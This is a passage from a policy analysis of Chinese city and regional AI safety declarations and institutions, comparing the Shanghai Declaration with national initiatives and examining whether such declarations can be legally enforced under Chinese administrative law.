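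Neither the Shenzhen commission's account of the laboratory's opening nor Hetao Zone's (2025) mentions a declaration. The laboratory is meant to help companies comply with national rules, which require providers of generative AI to assess the safety of their models. Qi Jiayin, a professor at Guangzhou University who works with the laboratory, said many companies struggle to do so. A shared service would make compliance cheaper. There was plenty of demand, since Guangdong already had 92 registered generative AI services, the second-highest number in China.

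Taibo's *Establishment of the Joint Laboratory for Generative Artificial Intelligence Security Development* (2025) lists the laboratory's other planned tasks, including writing industry safety standards and building a collection of Cantonese texts. Zhou Peng, a technology executive and another of the laboratory's experts, described the risks as unethical and unreliable answers. These accounts do not mention loss of control or biological weapons.

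The provincial cyberspace office leads the laboratory and also judges the models that the laboratory helps to prepare. Concordia AI notes that a generative AI service needs approval from both the provincial and the national regulator before it can register. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to work with the laboratory than to follow a declaration. This arrangement could also tempt the laboratory to coach companies for the regulator's test and neglect dangers that the test leaves out.

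The region's working group on AI standards has less to do with safety. Chen's *GBA AI standardization working group launched to boost cross-border innovation* reports its launch in Guangzhou on 8 September but doesn't give the year. The group's head, Wu Haiyun, spoke of turning research into standards, bringing products to market and exporting AI systems to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. The group could still write safety standards, but Chen mentions neither that aim nor a declaration.

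A forum in Guangzhou's Nansha district on 7 December 2025 had the theme "AI & Governance" and drew more than 800 experts. China Daily's *Greater Bay Area Science Forum highlights AI development* (2025) singles out two results, a report on technology trends and a Huawei model for industrial software, but doesn't mention any joint text on governance.

### City-backed safety bodies in Beijing and Shanghai

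Beijing has built up several safety organisations in a short time. The city established the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) in September 2024, and the institute answers to the municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. According to a profile published by Beijing Normal University, its job is to link safety research with industry self-regulation and government oversight. It also studies long-term risks. Its partners include Peking and Tsinghua universities and several companies, among them the AI security firm RealAI.

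The city later announced a "Collaborative Innovation Matrix for AI Safety Governance", a group of safety organisations, at the Zhongguancun Forum, Beijing's annual technology conference. One member is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Superalignment research aims to keep AI systems in line with human intentions even when they are much more capable than their human supervisors. Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* describes the lab's plans to test its methods on frontier models and develop a "Beijing Solution" for controlling superintelligence.

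Zeng Yi, who drafted the Beijing AI Principles, heads both the institute and the laboratory, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025). The principles' call for research on superintelligence has therefore been followed up to some extent, by the same person and with the city's support, though it took more than five years. The principles may have had little to do with this, since interest in the subject had grown around the world in the meantime.

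Beijing-AISI's national standing is less certain. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* examined the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the national network launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The members included BAAI and the Institute of Automation, where Zeng works and which leads the superalignment laboratory, but not Beijing-AISI. Zeng's colleagues were therefore still connected to the network, but it wasn't simply built around the city's institute.

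The Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center, another Beijing body, is much closer to industry. It opened on 1 March 2026 to test systems, assess risks and develop standards. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) presents it as support for a pilot zone in Mentougou, a western district that wants to attract AI companies. The announcement doesn't mention a declaration or say whether the centre will publish its test results.

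The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the West Bund Dialogue's initiators, is better documented than the safety laboratory that the city set up in July 2024. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as a government-backed institution that does technical research and evaluations and works with foreign partners. The laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are both members of CnAISDA.

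Shanghai's newer Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) concentrates on policy. It opened at Fudan University on 26 July 2025 with what it describes as strong support from the city. Its aims, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), are to help build governance capacity, coordinate policy and contribute to widely accepted international rules. These aims fit the diplomatic parts of the Shanghai Declaration better than its clause on testing.

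### How the texts compare

The best-documented local texts come from Shanghai and Beijing. Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Guangzhou, Chengdu, Hefei, Hong Kong, Macao and the Yangtze River Delta (the region around Shanghai) are not in the table below, but they may have issued texts too. Other bodies have also released texts in some of these places. On 24 July 2026, for example, an APEC forum on AI in Chengdu released a statement that encourages "safety-first" development and support for open-source models with strong safeguards. *《APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明》发布* (崔, 2026) presents the statement as a consensus among APEC's member economies, so it isn't a Chengdu declaration.

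| Text and date | Issuer | Signatories | Risks named | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai initiative, September 2018 | Experts at a WAIC forum; no issuing body named | None named | Self-improving and self-replicating machines, unclear liability, loss of privacy, unfair algorithms, military misuse | Possibly the 2019 initiative |
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | BAAI, with universities, research institutes and an industry league | The endorsing institutions | Loss of privacy, bias, unreliable systems, job losses, a "malicious AI race", AGI and superintelligence | A request for detailed guidelines, with no deadline |
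| Shanghai initiative, July 2019 | The city's expert advisory committee | None named | Loss of privacy, unfair or opaque algorithms, military use, incompatible standards | The committee and its secretariat; a call for papers and examples |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | The city of Shanghai | None | Data theft, hacking, disinformation, terrorist and criminal use, job losses | None specified |
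| West Bund Dialogue, July 2024 | 29 bodies, including Xuhui's government | The 29 initiators | None in particular | Regular meetings promised, with no schedule |

Privacy and fairness are the most common topics, appearing in every text except the West Bund Dialogue's, although the 2024 Shanghai Declaration treats fairness only briefly. Employment appears in both the Beijing AI Principles and the Shanghai Declaration. Both of Shanghai's early initiatives address military use, but the Shanghai Declaration does not, perhaps because including it would make it harder to win support from many governments.

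Disinformation and terrorist use of AI appear only in the Shanghai Declaration. The English accounts of the 2018 and 2019 initiatives are summaries, so the originals may have mentioned either. Disinformation's absence from the earlier texts would make sense, though, because tools that let anybody produce convincing fake text, images and video spread widely only after 2019.

Extreme risks, by contrast, dropped out of the later texts. Self-replication appears in the 2018 initiative and superintelligence in the 2019 Beijing principles, when both were distant prospects, but neither appears in the two texts from July 2024. This may have more to do with who wrote the texts than with the state of the technology. Scientists and industry experts produced the 2018 initiative and the Beijing principles, while the Shanghai Declaration was partly a diplomatic document. The West Bund Dialogue fits this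 explanation less well, since academics dominate its list of founders. The subject also remained part of local policy, since within a year Beijing had a laboratory working on the control of superintelligence.

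## Why do cities issue declarations, and do they lead or follow national policy?

Shanghai offers the best evidence on why a city would publish a declaration, because its officials have described their aims in public and comparable national texts exist from the year before and the year after the Shanghai Declaration. The city may have wanted to attract companies and investment, carry out a task for the central government, or test ideas that the centre could adopt later. All three could be partly true. If the centre set the task, the declaration should follow earlier national wording, while if the city was testing ideas, later national texts should repeat wording that first appeared in Shanghai's.

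### What Shanghai says it wants

When Chen Jining, the Party secretary, released the Declaration, he said its aim was the safe development of AI worldwide. Officials also gave a more local aim, telling China Daily that the Declaration and a UN-backed centre for AI in manufacturing, launched the same day, were part of Shanghai's effort to build a "highland of AI". *Gaodi* (高地), or highland, is a common word in Chinese policy for a place that leads its field. The city's AI law, Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022), has a similar goal of building a "world-class cluster" for the industry.

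The city's leaders also want a say in global rules. Concordia AI reported that before the 2025 conference, Chen met the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and other guests and spoke of building a global governance framework together. At the conference, Wu Wei, the executive vice mayor, said global consensus on AI safety and governance was urgently needed. Because a city has no vote at the United Nations, hosting national governments is one of the few ways it can take part in setting global rules.

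In July 2025, Shanghai set out five priorities for AI in the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025). The first four are about industry, applications, investment and talent, and the last is about governance, where the city aims to become a "pioneer" of cooperation on AI for good. Zhang Ying, who led the briefing, was then also director of the city's economy and informatization commission, which mainly deals with industrial policy and had announced the 2019 initiative.

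### Competition for companies

Shanghai has many rivals in attracting the AI industry. Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments to drive new quality productive forces* describes the AI bureaus that several local governments opened for this purpose in late 2025. Wenzhou in Zhejiang opened one in September, and Zhuhai and Guangzhou's Haizhu district followed in December. Haizhu alone has nearly 8,000 AI-related enterprises. The article mentions safety, ethics and privacy only at the end, in remarks by an official of an AI association.

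Shanghai offers companies mostly money and computing power. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Governance Events* (2026), an English version of a report in the state magazine Outlook Weekly, mentions 1 billion yuan a year in vouchers for computing power and an AI investment fund of 10 billion yuan. The city set up the fund in July 2024, the same month as the Declaration. One in four of the Shanghai AI companies that raised money in 2025 had received an investment from the fund.

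A declaration gives a company nothing comparable, though it might help companies that sell abroad. MiniMax, a model developer in Shanghai, earns more than 70% of its revenue overseas, and foreign customers may trust it more if its home city has a reputation for responsible AI. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, praised the city's officials in Outlook Weekly for their open minds and understanding of the industry, but did not mention their work on global governance.

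Competition therefore explains the conference better than it explains the Declaration. The organisers of WAIC 2025 expected more than 800 exhibitors, over half of them foreign or from elsewhere in China, and planned to introduce more than 200 startups to over 100 investment firms. An event of that size needs a public purpose and some news for its opening day, and a declaration provides both with little effort.

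### A task from the central government

There is stronger evidence that the city was acting on a task from the central government. In 2025, nine national bodies co-hosted WAIC with the city, including the foreign ministry, the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, answered reporters' questions alongside city officials at the July press briefing.

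The state media article *2024 World AI Conference governing AI for good and for all* (People's Daily Online, 2024) called the conference an important step in implementing Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Cai said the Declaration itself had the same purpose.

The foreign ministry also treats the Declaration as one of its own documents. Its arms control department's list of China's positions on AI, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, contains seven texts from 2022 to 2025, and the Shanghai Declaration is the only one named after a city. The ministry is unlikely to have adopted a city's views on the United Nations as national policy without at least approving them, though the listing doesn't prove that it drafted the Declaration.

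In April 2025, nine months after the Declaration, Xi visited an incubator for AI companies in Shanghai's Xuhui district and urged the city to lead in every aspect of AI development and governance, as an example to other regions. His instruction came too late to be the reason for the Declaration, but it helps explain how the city has presented its work since then. The July 2025 press release describes hosting WAIC to a high standard as a key step in carrying out Xi's instructions.

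The explanation fits Shanghai's older texts less well. Experts at a conference forum produced the 2018 initiative, and a local advisory committee issued the one in 2019, although CAC officials attended its meeting. Central authorities seem to have become more involved as the conference grew, and no premier attended it before 2024.

### What the city counts as implementation

The July 2025 press release lists "implementing the Shanghai Declaration" among its key governance actions but gives no details. The next two items are revising the 2022 AI law and setting up an expert committee on AI ethics. Because they are separate items, the city may not regard either as part of implementing the Declaration, even though an ethics committee would fit the clause on ethics review.

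The release then mentions the UN-backed manufacturing centre, an AI cooperation centre for the BRICS group of emerging economies, and "cooperative mechanisms" with 38 countries. The manufacturing centre can't be a result of the Declaration, since both date from the same day. The release doesn't define a cooperative mechanism or name the countries, and nine months later Outlook Weekly still gave the figure as 38.

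Outlook Weekly's report has a long passage on Shanghai's "solution" for AI governance, with more concrete examples:

- Prosecutors and police in Xuhui wrote guidelines for collecting electronic evidence in crimes that involve generative AI.
- The city's cyberspace office completed filings for 157 large models and gave individual compliance advice to more than 100 companies.
- The Xuhui incubator opened a centre that advises developers on data security and algorithm filing.

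The report never mentions the Declaration. Companies would have needed the filings anyway, because national rules require them.

Shanghai's main AI plan from this period, "Modelling Shanghai" (模塑申城), also has foundations other than the Declaration. The city government's General Office issued it in December 2024, five months after the Declaration. Its opening cites the national "AI Plus" strategy, which aims to spread AI through the economy, and the city's 2022 law. The plan's targets for the end of 2025 included more than 100 exaflops of computing capacity, about 50 open industry datasets and three to five incubators for large models.

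The Declaration is so broad that almost any AI programme in Shanghai could count as implementing it. For example, it promises to train more AI professionals, and 10,900 people in the city earned certificates as AI trainers in 2025. It also promotes AI in elderly care, and Shanghai had 122 "smart" care institutions by February 2026, though the city began building those in 2023, before the Declaration.

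### The wording of three texts

The Declaration followed a national text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and came a year before the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The Action Plan also came out of WAIC, and Concordia AI notes that it was issued in the conference's name rather than directly by the central government. The foreign ministry nevertheless lists it among China's positions.

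| Subject | 2023 Initiative | 2024 Declaration | 2025 Action Plan | First of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities of good AI | "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" | "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" | The same four nouns | National |
| Testing | "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | The same phrase | "risk testing and evaluation system" | National |
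| Tracing | "reviewed, monitored, and traced" | The same phrase | "traceability management systems" | National |
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "human decision-making and supervision", only for AI used in governance | None | National |
| Terrorists and criminals | A pledge to fight their misuse of AI | Nearly the same pledge | Only a general line on misuse | National |
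| United Nations | Discussions "within the United Nations framework" | The "main channel" | The "main channel" | Declaration |
| Data flows | None | "free and orderly flow", to "nourish AI development" | "lawful, orderly and free flow", for "more nourishment" | Declaration |
| Use in industry | None | "AI empowerment across industries" | The same phrase, as a heading | Declaration |
| Jobs | None | A pledge to watch and mitigate the effects | None | Declaration |
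| Public consultation | None | Consultations and surveys | None | Declaration |
| Industry self-discipline | None | Encouraged | None | Declaration |

Some differences between the English versions come from translation. For instance, the Initiative has "secure" where the later texts have "safety", but its Chinese text uses *anquanxing* (安全性), which could mean either.

The Declaration's safety clauses draw heavily on the Initiative. Both texts condemn the "theft, tampering, leaking" and illegal collection of personal information, in that order. Both also call for using AI to prevent AI risks and improve the technical capacity for governance. The Declaration adds the condition that people make the decisions and supervise.

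The Declaration's omissions are more revealing. The Initiative calls on countries, especially major ones, to be prudent about military AI, a clause the Declaration leaves out. The Initiative also opposes "drawing ideological lines", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which readers would have taken as criticism of American restrictions on chip exports. The Declaration reduces this to a wish to "avoid technical barriers". A milder text would have suited a conference trying to attract foreign companies and governments, so commercial motives may have influenced the wording even if the central government set the task.

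Several phrases appear in both the Declaration and the Action Plan but not in the Initiative. The passages on data are especially close, and both use the odd metaphor of nourishing AI. The introductions also share a sentence pattern, in which people can realise AI's full potential "only through" global cooperation in the Declaration and solidarity in the Action Plan. The Chinese wording may be even closer. The Action Plan's "spirit of openness and sharing" translates the Declaration's Chinese, as quoted in a Xinhua commentary, more literally than the Declaration's own English, "openness and shared benefit". Whoever drafted the Action Plan probably had the Declaration at hand.

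These phrases were new to this series of texts but not to national policy, so Shanghai didn't invent them. China's 2021 Data Security Law already included a commitment to the lawful, orderly and free flow of data. The premier had announced the AI Plus policy on using AI across industries in March 2024. The foreign ministry, which co-hosted the conference, handles questions about the role of the United Nations.

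The clauses on jobs, public consultation and self-discipline are more likely to have been local ideas, because a city government deals directly with workers, residents and companies. The Action Plan includes none of them. Most of the phrases it kept from the Declaration were already used by national bodies, which is consistent with the Declaration being a step in a national series rather than a local experiment.

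### The texts of July 2026

The national series continued at WAIC 2026, this time with ministries openly in charge. The NDRC and other departments released a plan for AI cooperation and development with eight initiatives on data, computing power, open-source ecosystems, applications, talent, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for the common good. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) linked the plan to Xi's description of AI as an international public good. It described the seventh initiative as cooperation on "AI safety governance", while Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) used the phrase "AI security and governance".

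The second plan, on AI ethics, calls on countries to manage ethics throughout an AI system's life and to sort risks into categories and tiers, an approach the 2023 Initiative also recommended. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the industry ministry guided the plan's release and will work with international organisations to carry it out. This gives outsiders a body to question about progress, which neither the Declaration nor the 2025 Action Plan named.

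The Chair's Statement from the same conference, in the news site Jiemian's English text, returns to the Initiative's positions on several points. It includes human control, the fight against terrorists' use of AI, and equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries, none of which are in the Action Plan. On data, it favours a "secure and orderly flow", without the word "free". It also devotes a full point to employment and calls for protecting workers' rights and dignity. The Declaration had raised employment two years earlier, but worry about AI and jobs was so widespread by 2026 that the drafters had little need of Shanghai's example.

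The Chair's Statement doesn't mention the Shanghai Declaration. Neither does Xi's keynote address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), which lists China's contributions since the 2023 Initiative. This may mean little, because Xi also left out the 2025 Action Plan. His list consists of a UN resolution, two programmes for international cooperation and the founding of WAICO, so he may have chosen to list actions of the Chinese state rather than documents issued in a conference's name.

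Researchers in Shanghai have also shifted their focus from the Shanghai Declaration to the Action Plan. Fudan University's 2025 report on global AI governance covered events since the Declaration. The next report, Yao (2026) in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, starts from the Action Plan and describes China's contribution as centred on it. The change may only reflect a habit of starting each year's report from the main text of the last conference.

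### Do local texts foreshadow national policy?

Ng of Concordia AI argues that local AI policies could be early signs of national ones. China has long tried out policies in a few places and extended the successful ones to the whole country. The policies on large models and artificial general intelligence in the six province-level jurisdictions she counted might therefore indicate what the central government will do next. She also mentions a senior official of the National People's Congress who seems to prefer local trials and flexible use of existing rules to an immediate national AI law. If other lawmakers agree, local experiments will matter more.

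Local laws can plausibly serve as tests for national ones. Shanghai was the first province-level government in China to pass a law for the AI industry. The law gives new kinds of business some room for trial and error, and the city was revising it by July 2025. National lawmakers can see which provisions companies use and what goes wrong. But many local policies follow national ones. Shanghai's December 2024 plan carries out a national strategy, and Wenzhou opened its AI bureau a month after the State Council issued detailed guidance on AI Plus in August 2025.

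Ng applied this argument only to policies. It is much weaker for declarations, because a trial has to produce results that somebody can judge. If a city gives companies cheap computing power or requires them to test their models, officials can later count the startups or the failed tests, but the Declaration has no programme of its own that could succeed or fail.

A declaration can still test how other countries react to its language. If foreign governments had objected to the Shanghai text, Beijing might have stopped promoting it and described it as the work of a city. That description would have been unconvincing, because the premier was at the conference and the text was on the foreign ministry's website.

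The July 2024 Declaration was also a mixed guide to the Action Plan. Both cover data, industry, testing and the United Nations. But the Declaration gave no indication that the Action Plan would address AI's own energy use or government bodies as early adopters, and it included jobs and public consultation, which the Action Plan does not. It also gave no indication of the Action Plan's long point on open-source software, which the national Initiative of 2023 had already supported.

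The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 were probably developed in parallel with the national principles, rather than serving as a model for them. An expert committee under the science ministry published the national principles about three weeks later, in June 2019. The two documents cover many of the same subjects, including privacy, fairness and shared responsibility, but three weeks is too short for anyone to have tried out the Beijing version, and the ministry backed the academy that led the release of the Beijing principles.

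Shanghai's 2018 initiative, which called for supervision of machines that improve or copy themselves, was further ahead of its time. The 2023 Initiative, the Declaration and the Action Plan don't mention self-improving machines. In his 2026 speech, Xi called for better measures to "forestall loss of control", a closely related danger, but nothing links his words to the Shanghai text. Scientists with access to the leadership are a likelier source. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he warned WAIC that AI that controls its own training could go beyond human control, though it isn't known whether he had told the Politburo the same thing.

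## Can a declaration be enforced?

No Chinese authority can lawfully fine a company or refuse it a licence merely for ignoring a local declaration. This follows mainly from two national statutes. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) determines who may make each kind of legal document and which one prevails in a conflict. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) calls it China's "statutory constitution" of lawmaking. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) determines which punishments each kind of document may create.

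A declaration's content can still become binding if a body with the right powers puts it into a different document. Officials can also pressure companies without relying on any document.

### The ranking of legal documents

The table combines Articles 72, 80, 81, 91 and 93 of the Legislation Law, which set out who can make which kinds of rules, with Articles 10 to 16 of the Penalty Law.

| Document | Who makes it | Penalties it may create | Example |
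|---|---|---|---|
| National law (法律) | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any, including detention | The Penalty Law itself |
| State Council regulation (行政法规) | The State Council | Any that do not restrict personal freedom | The 2024 regulation on network data security |
| Local regulation (地方性法规) | A provincial or city people's congress or its standing committee | Any that do not restrict personal freedom or revoke a business licence | Shanghai's 2022 AI law |
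| Ministry rule (部门规章) | Ministries and similar national bodies | Warnings, public criticism and limited fines, if no law or State Council regulation covers the matter | The 2023 interim measures on generative AI |
| Local government rule (地方政府规章) | Provincial and city governments | The same three, under the same condition | Shanghai's 2019 rules on normative documents |
| Normative document (规范性文件) | Governments and their departments, down to townships | None | A city department's notice |
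| Declaration (宣言) | Anyone | None | The Shanghai Declaration |

National laws outrank everything except the constitution. State Council regulations come next, above local regulations, ministry rules and local government rules. A local regulation outranks the rules of the government in the same place. But ministry rules and local government rules have equal authority, and the Legislation Law does not rank local regulations against ministry rules.

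That gap matters for AI because some of the main national AI rules are ministry rules. If Shanghai's congress allowed something that a CAC rule forbade, and it was unclear which applied, the State Council would have to intervene. Under Article 106, it could decide on its own that the local regulation applied. If it favored the ministry rule, it would have to refer the matter to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress.

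Local regulations can carry much heavier penalties than local government rules. According to guidance on the revised Penalty Law published by the Guangdong city of Meizhou, a local regulation can provide for confiscating a company's illegal gains, suspending its permits, restricting its operations or ordering it to close. A local government rule can provide only for warnings, public criticism or fines within a set limit. The standing committee of the province-level congress sets that limit, and Shanghai has had provisions on it for three decades (Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, 1996).

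When a national law already punishes an act, local legislators can fill in details but cannot go beyond the types and range of penalties in that law. They have more room when national rules create a duty but set no penalty. For example, if a State Council regulation required developers to keep records of their safety tests but set no penalty, Shanghai's congress could add a fine after consulting widely and explaining its reasons in writing to the State Council.

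Wang Kewen, a law professor at Soochow University, argues in *地方性法规设定行政处罚的空间* (2022) that local legislators should add a penalty only when necessary, and should first ask whether the duty is definite, reasonable and possible to perform, and whether officials can identify a breach. Most of the Shanghai Declaration would fail that test. For example, an inspector could not establish that a company had failed to make its AI "reliable", because the text has no standard of reliability.

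### Why a declaration cannot support a fine or a refusal

Article 16 of the Penalty Law forbids any normative document other than laws, regulations and rules to create a penalty. (The official English translation mentions only "administrative regulations", but the Chinese word, *fagui*, includes local regulations, which Article 12 expressly allows to create penalties.)

The Shanghai Declaration is probably not even a normative document. A notice from the State Council's General Office (2018) defines these as public documents that administrative bodies issue under their legal powers and procedures, that affect the rights and duties of citizens or organisations, and that have general binding force for a period. Shanghai's rules on normative documents (2019) use nearly the same definition and also require a legality review, a registration number, a date of entry into force and an expiry date,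 normally within five years. Their open-ended list of usual titles includes "provisions", "measures", "notice" and "opinions", but not "declaration".

Shanghai's 2023 implementing measures add that a document must go through this process even if only part of it affects people's rights and duties, so a single binding clause would have brought the whole Declaration under the rules. The Declaration gives no dates for entry into force or expiry, which suggests that the city did not think it contained such a clause.

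Whether the Declaration counts as a normative document makes no difference to enforcement. Shanghai's rules bar normative documents from creating penalties, licences or fees, adding conditions to existing licences, or unlawfully increasing anyone's duties. Those bans would apply to the Declaration if it were a normative document, and otherwise it isn't a recognised source of penalties.

Suppose a Shanghai developer releases a model without testing it, and an official wants to fine the company for disregarding the Declaration's clause on risk-based testing. Article 59 of the Penalty Law requires a written decision that states the violation and the legal basis for punishing it, and the official could supply neither. Under Article 38 of the same law, a penalty without a legal basis is invalid, and the company could apply for administrative reconsideration or sue. The official could fine the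 company only if it had also broken a binding rule, in which case the Declaration would not be needed to justify the fine.

Similar limits apply to licences. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019), national laws and State Council regulations or decisions can create a licence requirement. A local regulation can do so only where no national law or regulation covers the matter, and a province-level government can create a temporary requirement that lasts for a year. Article 17 bars all other normative documents from creating one, although the English translation is unclear on this point. Anyone who meets the statutory conditions has an equal right to the licence, so a city could not reject a driverless taxi operator for refusing to endorse its declaration. Filing is not formally a licence, but its requirements also come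 from national rules.

The Licensing Law gives voluntary norms one indirect role. Under Article 13, legislators need not create a licence where an industry body can regulate the matter through self-discipline. Companies therefore have a reason to write a convincing pact before anyone proposes a licence, because they can use it to argue that the licence isn't needed.

### How a city can turn a voluntary norm into law

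To make developers follow its declaration, a city has to legislate. Shanghai can do this with its ordinary powers because it ranks as a province. Its congress may pass local regulations on any local matter that the Legislation Law does not reserve for national law, as long as they don't contradict national laws or State Council regulations. It could require companies to test high-risk AI systems and fine those that don't. If a later national law conflicted with that requirement, the requirement would lose its force. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress could also annul it.

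The city government, which released the Declaration, has less power than the congress. When a local regulation is urgently needed but not ready, the government can issue a temporary rule, but it must ask the congress for a regulation to keep the measures in place after two years. Article 93 also bars local government rules from adding to companies' duties without a basis in a law or regulation.

Shenzhen, by contrast, is a city under a province. Article 81 limits the ordinary regulations of such cities to matters such as urban management, environmental protection, historic preservation and community governance, and the province must approve them. AI fits awkwardly into that list, but Shenzhen is also a special economic zone, one of the areas that China opened to market reforms from 1980. Under Article 84, its congress can pass separate regulations for the zone on the basis of a national authorisation,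 and Shenzhen passed its AI law as one of these. Article 101 gives such regulations priority inside the zone where they depart from national laws or regulations, provided the departure is within the terms of the authorisation.

Shanghai has had a comparable power for its Pudong district since 2021. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress authorised it on 10 June that year, according to the legislature's list of laws on the congress system, and the 2023 amendment added it to the Legislation Law. The city's congress makes regulations under this power, and they apply only in Pudong. They may depart from national laws, State Council regulations and ministry rules to try out reforms, according to *用好中央立法授权 以高质量法治赋能高质量发展*, an account on the Shanghai justice bureau's website.

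The congress passed 18 of them in a little over two years. All had fewer than 40 articles, and the quickest took two to three months. Four more followed in 2024, on bonded maintenance, commercial mediation, architects' liability and electronic certificates, according to the Pudong New Area government's *Shanghai pioneers in local legislation to advance reform, innovation* (2025).

The closest AI example is Pudong's rules on driverless equipment. In November 2022, Shanghai's congress passed a regulation on driverless cars in Pudong, which left detailed rules for other driverless equipment to local authorities. Pudong's congress committee approved such rules in June 2023, giving the equipment a legal status and a right to use public roads, which no national law had done. In its report on the rules, the justice bureau gave the industry's urgent need for legal clarity as the reason for them,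 so they show rapid local lawmaking on AI but not a pledge becoming law.

Pudong's special power is also of limited use for safety pledges. It matters when a city wants to depart from national law, for example by allowing driverless vehicles. A duty to test models or report accidents usually adds to national requirements without contradicting them, so Shanghai could impose it through an ordinary citywide regulation.

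Districts and regional groupings have fewer options. Xuhui, which co-founded the West Bund Dialogue, can issue normative documents but not local regulations or rules. A region such as the Yangtze River Delta has no congress of its own, although Article 83 lets the congresses of its provinces and cities coordinate their legislation and apply it in their own areas. Coordination is harder in the Greater Bay Area because Hong Kong and Macao legislate under their own systems.

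It is hard to establish whether any of China's local declarations has become law in this way. Shanghai passed its AI law in 2022, so its drafters could have drawn on the city's 2018 and 2019 initiatives. But privacy, fairness and ethics were common topics by then, so an overlap in subject would not prove borrowing.

### Standards, money, contracts and courts

A voluntary norm can gain force without a city passing a law. In AI, the clearest way this happens is through technical standards. In August 2023 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a voluntary guide on labelling AI-generated content. In March 2025 the authorities issued a mandatory national standard on the same subject. Companies have had to label such content since that September, when the standard took effect together with labelling rules from the CAC and other agencies.

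A city can't turn a declaration into a mandatory standard alone. Under China's Standardization Law, only national standards can be mandatory, while local and industry standards are recommendations. A standard also needs testable requirements. TC260 could specify where a label must appear on an image, but turning a call for AI that people can "review, monitor and trace" into such a requirement would take years of technical work.

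A city could enforce safety commitments more quickly by attaching conditions to public money. It could require companies to run certain safety tests before they receive vouchers for computing power, or include the tests in the terms of a public tender. Losing a subsidy for breaking its conditions is different from paying a fine, since the company chose to apply. Guidelines that the Party and State Council offices issued in March 2022, which cover AI among other fields, already provide for recovering research grants after ethical violations. The Shanghai Declaration has no such link to funding.

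A private contract can also make a declaration enforceable. A bank that buys a chatbot could require the supplier to follow a particular safety pledge, and could sue for breach of contract if the supplier didn't. Some voluntary norms can apply even if the contract doesn't specify quality, because Article 511 of the Civil Code applies mandatory national standards first, then recommended national standards, then industry standards. Declarations are not on that list, so the bank would have to write one into the contract, and a vague clause would still be hard to enforce.

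Chinese courts have given weight to industry pacts. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court decided a dispute between Tencent and the security company Qihoo 360, whose software interfered with Tencent's QQ messaging service. Qihoo objected that the lower court had consulted a self-discipline pact from the Internet Society of China, but the Supreme People's Court upheld the approach. It reasoned that such pacts often reflect an industry's accepted business ethics, so judges may use them as evidence of those ethics after checking that their content is lawful and fair. A 2022 judicial interpretation confirmed that courts may consult such pacts in unfair competition cases.

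The 2026 Wuzhen pact on AI agents could matter in the same way if one signatory sued another over an agent that interfered with its app. The Shanghai Declaration would be much less useful to a judge because it describes governments' aims more than companies' normal conduct.

In negligence cases, binding rules are a more obvious source for the standard of care than voluntary declarations. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI company liable for generating images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without the rights holder's permission. The court relied on the national rules for generative AI and found that the company had not taken reasonable care, because it had no proper complaints channel, no warnings to users and no clear labels. It did not need an industry pledge to reach that finding, though a court could treat one as further evidence of what a careful developer does.

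### Does "voluntary" mean anything under informal pressure?

This argument applies only when officials act through formal decisions, and they often don't. Chinese regulators regularly summon companies for talks (约谈, *yuetan*), at which officials raise a problem and the company promises to fix it. In September 2019 the industry ministry summoned the company Momo over ZAO, an app that put users' faces onto film actors, because of concerns about users' data. In March 2021 the CAC and the police ministry had local offices summon 11 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, over voice-chat and deepfake services that had not gone through safety assessments.

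The Penalty Law does not list a summons as a penalty, so a summoned company cannot count on the protections that come with a fine, such as a written decision that states its legal basis. The company could complain, but it may soon need the same regulator to approve its next product.

Talks can also produce "voluntary" pledges. In April 2021, three days after the market regulator announced an 18.2 billion yuan fine for Alibaba, it and two other agencies called in 34 internet companies. They gave the companies a month to correct their conduct and told them to commit publicly to obeying the law. The regulator then posted the commitments online. Each was formally a *chengnuo*, a company's own promise, but a company that refused to make one would have taken a serious risk.

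The objection is right about company pledges, but it doesn't show that local declarations have any force of their own. Officials held all three of these meetings before the Shanghai Declaration existed. Their leverage came from existing laws and from their power over the companies' business. The Cybersecurity Law, for example, lets authorities at the provincial level and above summon a network operator when they find a significant security risk. If Shanghai withdrew its Declaration, its officials could still summon the same companies for the same reasons.

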